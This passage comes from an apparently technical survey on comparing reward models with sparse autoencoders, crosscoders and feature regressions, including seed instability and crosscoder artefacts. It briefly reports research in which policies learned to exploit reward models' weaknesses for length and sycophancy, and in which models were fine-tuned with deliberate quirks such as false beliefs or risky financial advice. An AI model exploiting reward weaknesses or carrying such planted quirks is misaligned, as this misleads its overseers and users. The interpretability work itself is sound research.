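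| How they selected pairs | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 labels lowered safety by nine points, while swapping ten times as many did not reduce chat performance. The features therefore identify pairs that affect safety in particular. The evidence that they can also improve a reward model is weaker. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2, but removing random pairs gave results between 91.2 and 93.0.

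Each of these results comes from a newly trained model, so the experiment does not show that the original reward model's scores depended on the 32 features. A simple text search for refusals might also have selected many of the same pairs.

### Building the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the approximation with a new kind of reward model called SARM. They trained an SAE halfway through a Llama 3 language model on 50 million text sequences. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the activation has entries, which comes to 65,536 features for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 192 active at once. They then discarded the second half of the language model along with the SAE's decoder, and attached a score head directly to the feature activations:

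r = Σ fᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the learned weight of feature i. The decomposition is exact because the score has no other terms. During preference training, the encoder stays fixed while the score head and the layers below the SAE change. Changes in those layers can alter what activates a feature, so feature descriptions have to come from text run through the finished reward model, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' work.

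Most of the reported weights have the expected sign. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for unethical or dangerous advice has a weight of −0.00088. A feature that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071, but the texts that activate it include a stock offer to answer further questions. If that offer is enough to activate the feature, a polite closing line raises the score, even though the feature's description doesn't mention one.

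Because each feature has its own weight, an engineer can edit one and affect only the responses that activate it. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety, scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for the remaining responses. But the remaining responses included both bad responses to safety prompts and all responses to other prompts, so a rise in scores for the bad responses could have gone unnoticed.

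This design did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. But SARM is a new reward model, so studying it can't explain why two existing ones disagree. *SteerRM* (2026) applies SAEs to existing models and suppresses features related to format.

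### Features that track completeness

A feature can separate high-reward from low-reward text without representing quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. The SAE's full set of features hardly separated the two groups, with a silhouette score of 0.005 (1 would be perfect separation). Keeping only the features that individually distinguished the groups raised the score to 0.79.

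High-reward and low-reward solutions also differed in simple properties of the text. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and their median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, respectively. A classifier that used only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section ended properly reached an AUC of 0.70 ± 0.20, and one that used the words themselves reached 0.84. An existing SAE trained on ordinary text had no feature that met the same selection criterion.

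Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly track whether a solution is complete. They studied a language model's activations, but reward model features could easily do the same, since complete answers tend to be better. An engineer should check how well length and formatting alone predict when a feature is active before describing it as "sound reasoning".

### The dictionary depends on its own seed

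To compare two reward models, an engineer could train an SAE on each and look for features that only one model has. But even two SAEs trained on the same network have different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. Because features have no fixed order, they used the Hungarian algorithm to match each feature in one SAE's dictionary with exactly one in the other's, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.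 In smaller dictionaries for the language model Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features without a match were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a feature can be easy to interpret and still not reappear.

The share of matching features varies greatly with the method. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs of the same network. They counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour, and they trained the SAEs on just 1.5 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more features active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

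### Which features come back

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, it measured the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. The average share was about 75%. Around 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and around 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

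Stable features carried most of the useful information. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions.

Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to grammatical constructions and meanings. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and a phrase for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

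This is a problem for studying formatting, which consists largely of surface marks such as bullets, asterisks and capitalised headings. If one reward model's dictionary has a feature for bullet points and the other's does not, the difference may come only from the SAE seed. However, Gerasimov and colleagues studied language models. A reward model's final activation reflects a whole response, so its formatting features may not be equally unstable.

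Together, the unstable features spanned fewer dimensions of the activation space than the stable ones, and they occupied roughly the same region with every seed, so they were not simply noise. Each SAE seems to have learned different axes within that region. To check that this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

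Two SAEs can split the same part of an activation into different features that make the same total contribution to the score. Suppose the formatting part of an activation is (2, 2, 1), and the score head's weights for these three dimensions are (1, −1, 1). One SAE learns the three axes as separate features, which contribute +2, −2 and +1, for a total of +1. Another learns a single feature in the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has an activation of 3 and also contributes +1. This feature's cosines with the three axes are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so none of the axes would count as a match. Adding up the contributions of all the formatting features is therefore safer than comparing features one at a time, as long as the two groups cover the same part of the activation.

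The choice of sparsity rule also affects stability. In GPT-2, only 0.3% of the features in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by pooling the features of several TopK SAEs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

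### When the most important features are the least stable

Delisle and Tan found an exception to the rule that stable features matter most. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at certain tokens, often the first. One direction then holds most of the variance. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each seed leads to a different combination. Removing any of these features does a lot of damage, so they rank as the most important. In five of the ten models tested, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

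To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Engineers using an existing SAE can instead exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01.

SAEs trained on a reward model's final activation may not have this problem. At the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the largest direction accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features matched without any correction. Engineers can check this in their own model by measuring how much of the variance the largest direction accounts for.

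### Matching features by their effects

Reward models built on different base models share no axes, so engineers have to match their features by which texts activate them. They can run the same responses through both models and compare the features' activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested this kind of matching on an image model, using 50,000 images. Matching by activations and matching by direction ranked dictionary training methods in the same order for consistency across seeds.

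Even within one network, features that point in the same direction can affect the output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li used an SAE with random directions or shuffled the matches.

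Li also derived the corresponding error at the layer where the SAE sits:

error = 1 + ρ² − 2ρ·c·a

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, a is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and ρ is the size of the second list divided by the size of the first. If the activations are identical (a = ρ = 1) and c is 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, the error is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. Two features can therefore count as shared and still have clearly different effects.

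Removing feature i at a reward model's final layer lowers the score by exactly fᵢ(w·dᵢ). An engineer can therefore calculate the effect without running the network again, then divide it by the model's score spread s.

### Comparing reward models despite unstable dictionaries

A comparison should use several SAEs per reward model and count a difference between the models only if it is larger than the differences among SAEs trained on the same model. With five SAEs per model, there are ten pairs of SAEs within each model and 25 pairs across the two. If about 60% of features match within each model and 58% match across them, the result is not evidence that the models have different features. If only 35% match across them, the models probably do differ.

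The SAEs in each comparison should start from different random values. Borobia and colleagues used the variation between seeds as a baseline when they studied pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. They found that 50% to 80% of features matched between the original and lightly pruned networks, but only 1.1% to 3.9% matched between seeds on one network. Features should not match better after pruning than they do between seeds on the unchanged network. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for the comparisons with pruned networks, so the SAEs they matched probably started from the same random values. Paulo and Belrose had warned that a shared seed can produce such matches.

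Training several SAEs on each reward model also helps when comparing individual features. Suppose a bullet-point feature appears in all five of reward model A's dictionaries and has a 60% chance of appearing in any one of reward model B's. It would be missing from a single B dictionary 40% of the time, but from all five only 1% of the time. If the chance were 25%, as for the features in the artificial plane, it would be missing from all five 24% of the time, so its absence would be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

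For such features, engineers can compare the total contribution of the formatting features instead. If this total accounts for 1.4 to 1.7 points of a score gap in A's five dictionaries and 0.2 to 0.5 points in B's, the difference is too large to attribute to the SAE seeds. If A's totals ranged from −0.3 to 1.9, the comparison would be inconclusive.

These repeated SAEs are in addition to the repeated fine-tuning runs that any controlled comparison needs. Nadaf estimates that training an SAE on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 8 to 24 hours on a single A100 processor, so ten SAEs would take 80 to 240 hours. Training one dictionary on both reward models would remove the matching step, though its features could still depend on the seed.

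## Learning one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary from two or more models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), partly to find what fine-tuning changes inside a language model. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for it.

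### One code, two decoders

An engineer runs the same text through models A and B and records an activation from each, h_A and h_B. Each model has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs together and applies a sparsity rule, which gives one list of feature activations fᵢ for both models. Each feature then has two directions, one for rebuilding A's activation and one for rebuilding B's:

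ĥ_A = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ + b_A

ĥ_B = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ + b_B

The two models can have different widths, since neither ever uses the other's matrices. In the original version, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. A feature with length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as two separate features that each have length 1 in only one model. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared feature would add √2, about 1.41, which is less than the two separate features would add. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this alternative does not produce features specific to one model.

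The relative decoder norm measures how far a feature belongs to model A:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

| Feature (invented) | Length in A | Length in B | R | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Apologies | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Shared, stronger in A |
| Legal citations | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Specific to A |
| Rhyme | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Specific to B |

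The cut-offs are conventional. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive when R is above 0.95 or below 0.05. R depends on the overall size of each model's activations, so engineers should scale both models to the same average size before training.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The values of R fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had repurposed existing concepts in those cases. They could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

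### False differences from the L1 penalty

Some of those model-specific features may have been artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature always fires at the same strength and moves A's activation by 1.0 and B's by 0.25, so that R should be 0.80. If λ is 0.5, each model's share of the loss is

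(true size − decoded size)² + 0.5 × decoded size

This is lowest when the decoded size is 0.25 below the true size. The crosscoder decodes 0.75 in A and nothing in B, and R becomes 1.00. B still has the feature, but the crosscoder leaves it in B's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the same property from different features in the two models. In the simplest case, it learns one feature for model A and another for model B that fire on the same text. Together they incur the same L1 penalty as one shared feature, so the penalty does not push the crosscoder to merge them.

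To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems specific to one model and measure how much of it appears in the other model's reconstruction error, which indicates shrinkage, and in its reconstruction, which indicates decoupling. They applied this test to Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. Most of the 3,176 features an L1 crosscoder had labelled specific to the chat model failed.

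BatchTopK sparsity largely avoids the problem. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k strongest activations, weighted by the lengths of the feature's directions, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise length directly, so it doesn't push weak directions all the way to zero. The limit on activations also discourages duplicate features, because they use two activations where one would be enough.

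Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels mattered for behaviour. They added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most chat-specific decoder norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half with the less chat-specific norms closed more of the gap.

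This error would be a problem when comparing reward models. If two models both represent length, but one does so more weakly, an L1 crosscoder could make it look as if only the other had a length feature.

### The pull towards shared features

The standard objective also has the opposite bias, toward shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model that uses it. A feature shared by both models then lowers the total loss by 4, while a feature specific to one model lowers it by 2. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything in the activations, training fills it with shared features first.

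Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. When a dictionary of 1,024 features had to cover 700 true ones, features exclusive to one model fired more often than shared ones, apparently because an exclusive feature was useful enough to learn only if it combined several properties. With 4,096 features for 450 true ones, the difference disappeared. Real models resemble the first case. Their exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. To address this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, gave them the same direction in both models and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual one. These features captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features became easier to interpret.

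A "shared" label can also be doubtful. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a small ordinary (dense) network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder's objective overestimates what the models share.

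The cosine between a feature's directions in two reward models is informative when the models share a base, but almost uninformative when one is based on Llama and the other on Gemma. Those two networks were trained separately from scratch, so their axes don't correspond, and a feature that represents exactly the same property in both could easily have a cosine near zero. For the same reason, it makes little sense to force designated features to share a direction in such a pair.

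### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, designed for models with different architectures. It divides the dictionary before training into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. The A-only features never help reconstruct B's activations, so training can't turn them into shared features.

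On artificial data with 2,048 true features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive features than the alternatives did, especially with small dictionaries. It usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these extra errors because further tests can rule out false positives but can't recover features that the crosscoder missed.

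They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. But most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

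In a test relevant to reward models, the researchers took a direction for sycophancy that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder, used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations, and added it there. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

Across three runs with different seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three and the American exceptionalism feature in two. The method also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The engineer fixes the number of reserved features in advance, so finding a full set of them is not evidence that the models differ.

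In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested the design on that harder case, comparing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning for using software tools. Amplifying a single reserved feature raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder's best result was 70 points with 33 features, and it reached 57.5 with only two. With 40 prompts per test, the differences between these figures are within the margin of error. The shared features must also have carried part of the new skill, because passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders raised its tool correctness from 0 to 6.8% on average.

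### Small changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can alter behaviour a lot while barely moving the activations, and a crosscoder gains little by representing such a small change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two activations:

delta loss = ‖(h_B − h_A) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

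The sum includes only the 80% of features not designated as shared, so the shared features can't account for the difference. Subtracting h_A from h_B requires both to use the same axes, which limits the method to models derived from the same base model. To bring out the difference, the researchers had the base model answer some prompts and the fine-tuned model answer others, then ran all the answers through both models.

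The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. A test on a model counted as a success if changing one of the three features with the most extreme relative norms changed the behaviour, and the texts that activated that feature fitted the quirk. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the version with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five. Its weakest success was on a model that had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, where changing the feature had little effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

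When Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama, the relative norms of the non-shared features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not seem to produce false differences. But each of the ten models had one deliberate change, whereas two reward models trained on the same broad preference data may differ in many small ways.

### A proposed comparison of two reward models

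Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder trained on two reward models. Zhang and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder into a single reward model, and *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation* trained separate autoencoders on a small language model after RLHF and on its base. In the closest work, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare three language models with versions tuned on preference data, and sorted shared features by whether tuning had preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected them. But they studied policies, and took activations at the end of the prompt, before any response. The procedure proposed below adapts these methods to reward models and still needs testing.

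The crosscoder's training text should include samples from late in policy training and the responses that each reward model picks in best-of-n, since the two models often disagree on such text. Running both models' picks through both models repeats the contrast that Kassem and colleagues used. Some disagreements should stay out of training so that the engineer can check the explanation on pairs the crosscoder has not seen.

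The final activation is the natural place to train the dictionary, because each feature's contribution to the score is exact there, apart from the reconstruction error. This also avoids the need to align tokens. Llama and Qwen split text differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to match up their tokens throughout each text, but the end of the response is the same place for both models. However, each response supplies only one pair of final activations, and Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs. Training on activations from every token first, then on the final ones, would help.

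Features at the last layer may also mean little more than "good response". If so, a second crosscoder on earlier layers could show what feeds into them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest letting the crosscoder cover several layers of each model when the two have different numbers of layers.

Next, compute how much each feature is worth to each model. Let w_A and w_B be the score heads and s_A and s_B the models' score spreads. The reward weights of feature i are

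αᵢ = w_A·dᵢᴬ / s_A and βᵢ = w_B·dᵢᴮ / s_B

If Δfᵢ is how much more strongly the feature fires on one response than on the other, the difference between the two models' normalised margins is

Σ Δfᵢ(αᵢ − βᵢ) + error

Each weight comes from one model's own direction and score head, so the formula works even if the models have unrelated axes. In this invented example, a padded answer competes with a concise and more accurate one:

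| Feature | R | α (model A) | β (model B) | Δf, padded minus concise | Effect on A's margin | Effect on B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +2 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Headings | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0 | +1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Model A prefers the padded answer and model B the concise one. A search for features specific to one model would find only the headings feature, which accounts for 0.2 of the 1.2-point difference. Without it, A would still prefer the padded answer by 0.7. The length feature accounts for the other 1.0, although its relative norm is exactly 0.5. If A gave length the same weight as B does, it would prefer the concise answer by 0.1.

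Engineers should therefore rank features by their average contribution to the disagreements, Δfᵢ(αᵢ − βᵢ), and use the relative norm only to describe the features they find. They should also report how much of the disagreement is in the error term. Minder and colleagues found that even BatchTopK crosscoders left a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour in the reconstruction error.

### When the models share a base

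Shared features with different reward weights probably matter most when two reward models start from the same base model, because they begin with identical features and preference training is short compared with pretraining. In the extreme case, Banerjee and colleagues trained ten score heads on one frozen network, so only the reward weights could differ.

Research on language models gives some support for this. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that learned from a stronger model's feedback on their own answers. In three settings, training created no new features, and the firing rates of more than 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found that a base model and its fine-tuned versions shared most features, but supervised fine-tuning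 on worked solutions added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the old ones. Reward models also learn from labelled examples, but a preference label contains far less information than a worked solution, so it is hard to say which result they would resemble.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for both models, so it can't directly represent a case in which A detects flattery in a response and B does not, and it can miss that difference. Minder and colleagues list a related limitation, that the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text.

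Yu and colleagues found a way round this that should carry over to two reward models with common axes. The engineer feeds A's activation into both encoders and records the features, then does the same with B's. Using only A's encoder for A would be less reliable, because when two models' activations are nearly the same, training settles the sum of the encoders but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value. With separate readings Δfᵢᴬ and Δfᵢᴮ, a feature's contribution to the disagreement splits in two:

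αᵢΔfᵢᴬ − βᵢΔfᵢᴮ = (αᵢ − βᵢ)Δfᵢᴬ + βᵢ(Δfᵢᴬ − Δfᵢᴮ)

The first term is large when the models weight the same property differently, and the second is large when one model represents the property as present and the other does not.

When reward models are built on different base models, features specific to one model are more plausible, and a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is the better tool. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that even then, an exclusive feature does not mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama and Gemma can presumably both represent freedom and love, so the leanings that Christian and colleagues found could well come from different weights on shared features.

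In either case, the engineer should repeat the comparison with several crosscoder seeds, as with separate SAEs. It also helps to train a crosscoder on a reward model and an exact copy of that model. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder will still use the features reserved for each model, even though the two models are identical. Those features' apparent contributions to the score give a baseline for the real comparison.

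## Tracing a disagreement to a cue and testing the cause

An engineer can use edited pairs, probes and crosscoders to list cues that two reward models may weight differently, and then has to work out how much of the disagreement each cue accounts for. This is simple arithmetic if both models' scores are roughly weighted sums of a few properties. But the weights usually come from correlations, so each cue also needs a causal test.

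### Splitting the gap between two margins

For two responses to one prompt, let Δₖ be how much more of property k the first response has than the second. Model A gives property k the weight aₖ and model B gives it bₖ, both in units of the model's own score spread. The models' margins are m_A = Σ aₖΔₖ and m_B = Σ bₖΔₖ. The gap between them splits up in the same way as for crosscoder features:

G = m_A − m_B = Σ (aₖ − bₖ)Δₖ

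Each term is one property's contribution to the disagreement. Suppose the properties are correctness, length in hundreds of words, and agreement with the user. The first response scores one point lower on correctness than the second, is two hundred words longer, and agrees with the user equally.

| Property | Weight in A | Weight in B | Δ | Effect on A's margin | Effect on B's margin | Contribution to the gap |
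|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Length | 0.6 | −0.2 | +2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Agreement | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +0.2 | −1.4 | +1.6 |

Model A scores the longer response slightly higher, while model B scores the more correct one clearly higher. Length accounts for the whole gap of 1.6 between the models. Correctness has the largest weight in both models, but it adds nothing to the gap because that weight is the same in each. Agreement adds nothing here because the two responses don't differ in it, though it could matter a lot for another pair.

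Contributions can also cancel. If two responses are equally correct and the first is a hundred words longer and two points more agreeable, length contributes +0.8 and agreement −0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.2. As percentages of the gap, these would be 400% and −300%, so contributions to a single pair are better reported in points. For a large set of pairs, an engineer can calculate each cue's share by multiplying its contribution to each pair by that pair's gap, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared gaps. The shares, including one for whatever the cues leave unexplained, add up to 100%.

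### When cues occur together

Nobody knows the true weights of a real reward model, so engineers have to estimate them. One way is to regress G on the Δₖ over many pairs, which estimates each difference aₖ − bₖ directly. This breaks down if the cues rise and fall together. Suppose that the longer response in every pair is also more agreeable, by half a point per hundred words. With the weights in the table, the gap grows by 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 for every extra hundred words. Three very different explanations then fit the data perfectly:

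| Explanation | Weight difference for length | Weight difference for agreement | Gap per extra hundred words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true weights | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.65 |
| Length alone | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Agreement alone | 0 | 1.3 | 0.65 |

The last explanation attributes the models' whole disagreement to the agreement cue and even has the wrong sign for the difference in that cue's weight between the models. No amount of similar data would rule this explanation out, but pairs in which someone has edited only the length would.

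Real cues overlap less than this, but they do overlap. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses tended to get higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 over 1,200 responses and up to 0.55 within one category of prompt. The audit could not determine whether the judges gave higher scores because of length itself or because long responses contained more flattery. In another category the correlation was slightly negative, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive, which suggests that the judges weren't scoring on length alone.

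The variance inflation factor is a common check for overlap between cues. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one cue's variance that the other cues can predict. The standard error of the cue's weight grows with the square root of this factor. If two cues have a correlation of 0.55, the standard error is about 20% larger than if they were unrelated, and a bigger sample can offset that increase. At a correlation of 0.95, it is more than three times as large. A bigger sample can't correct a biased label, though. If the judges do mark long answers as more sycophantic, the "sycophancy" variable partly measures length.

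Examining the model's internal features may not separate the cues either. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which responses that exploited a reward model's weakness for length occupied almost the same region of its representation space as responses that exploited its weakness for sycophancy. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also detected the other, and a policy trained to exploit one weakness came to exploit both.

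### Reporting what the cues leave out

A regression always divides the gap among the cues it includes, whether or not they explain much of it. The share of variance it explains should therefore come from pairs that played no part in fitting it:

R² = 1 − Σ(G − Ĝ)² / ΣG²

Here Ĝ is the gap that the fitted weights predict. R² is misleadingly high on the pairs used for fitting. For example, 84 features of pure noise fitted to 200 pairs will explain about 42% of the variance in those pairs (84/200) and none in new ones.

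Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give a good example of how to report this. They trained a small Llama-based reward model 25 times on random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. They then fitted a small neural network that uses 84 measured features of the responses, along with metadata about users and conversations, to predict how often the reward models rank a pair correctly. The features include length, complexity, emotion, politeness, sycophancy and compliance with the request.

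For pairs the reward models had not seen, the network explained 52% of the variance in one dataset and 38% in another, measured on a held-out fifth of the pairs. That left 48% and 62% unexplained, even with a much longer list of cues than most engineers would use. Part of the remainder is probably noise, since each figure for an unseen pair averages only five training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues predicted the accuracy of one kind of reward model, not the gap between two models, so their percentages don't carry over directly.

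The strongest predictor in the first dataset was which of 21 language models had written each response. An engineer who tested only for length, lists and flattery would have missed it. A remainder can contain untested cues like this one, cues that the labels measure badly, cues whose weight changes from prompt to prompt, and quirks of a particular training run.

### SEAL: what extra preference data changed

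In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of regression to two OpenAssistant reward models that use the same 435-million-parameter DeBERTa network. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on data for question answering, summarisation and following instructions. It trained the later model on the same data plus HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

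GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features. Two were "target" features that HH-RLHF is supposed to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression was

r = αᵢ + Σ βₖtₖ + error

where tₖ records whether the response has feature k, and αᵢ is a separate constant for each prompt, which absorbs the offset C(x). The coefficient βₖ is the number of points that the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

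| Feature | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | +2.94 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 | +0.73 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | −1.60 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | −0.59 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 | +0.18 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | −0.62 |

The two models' scores span similar ranges, so the last column is a fair estimate of how their weights differ. Most of the changes are what we would expect from the new data. The later model rewards harmlessness, penalises breaches of privacy and gives eloquence less weight. It also appears to penalise coherence, though it probably doesn't favour incoherent responses. Coherent responses are usually helpful and eloquent too, so this coefficient depends on the unusual responses in which coherence and helpfulness differ. Revel and colleagues removed features with a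 variance inflation factor above 5, but weaker correlations between features can still make a coefficient hard to interpret.

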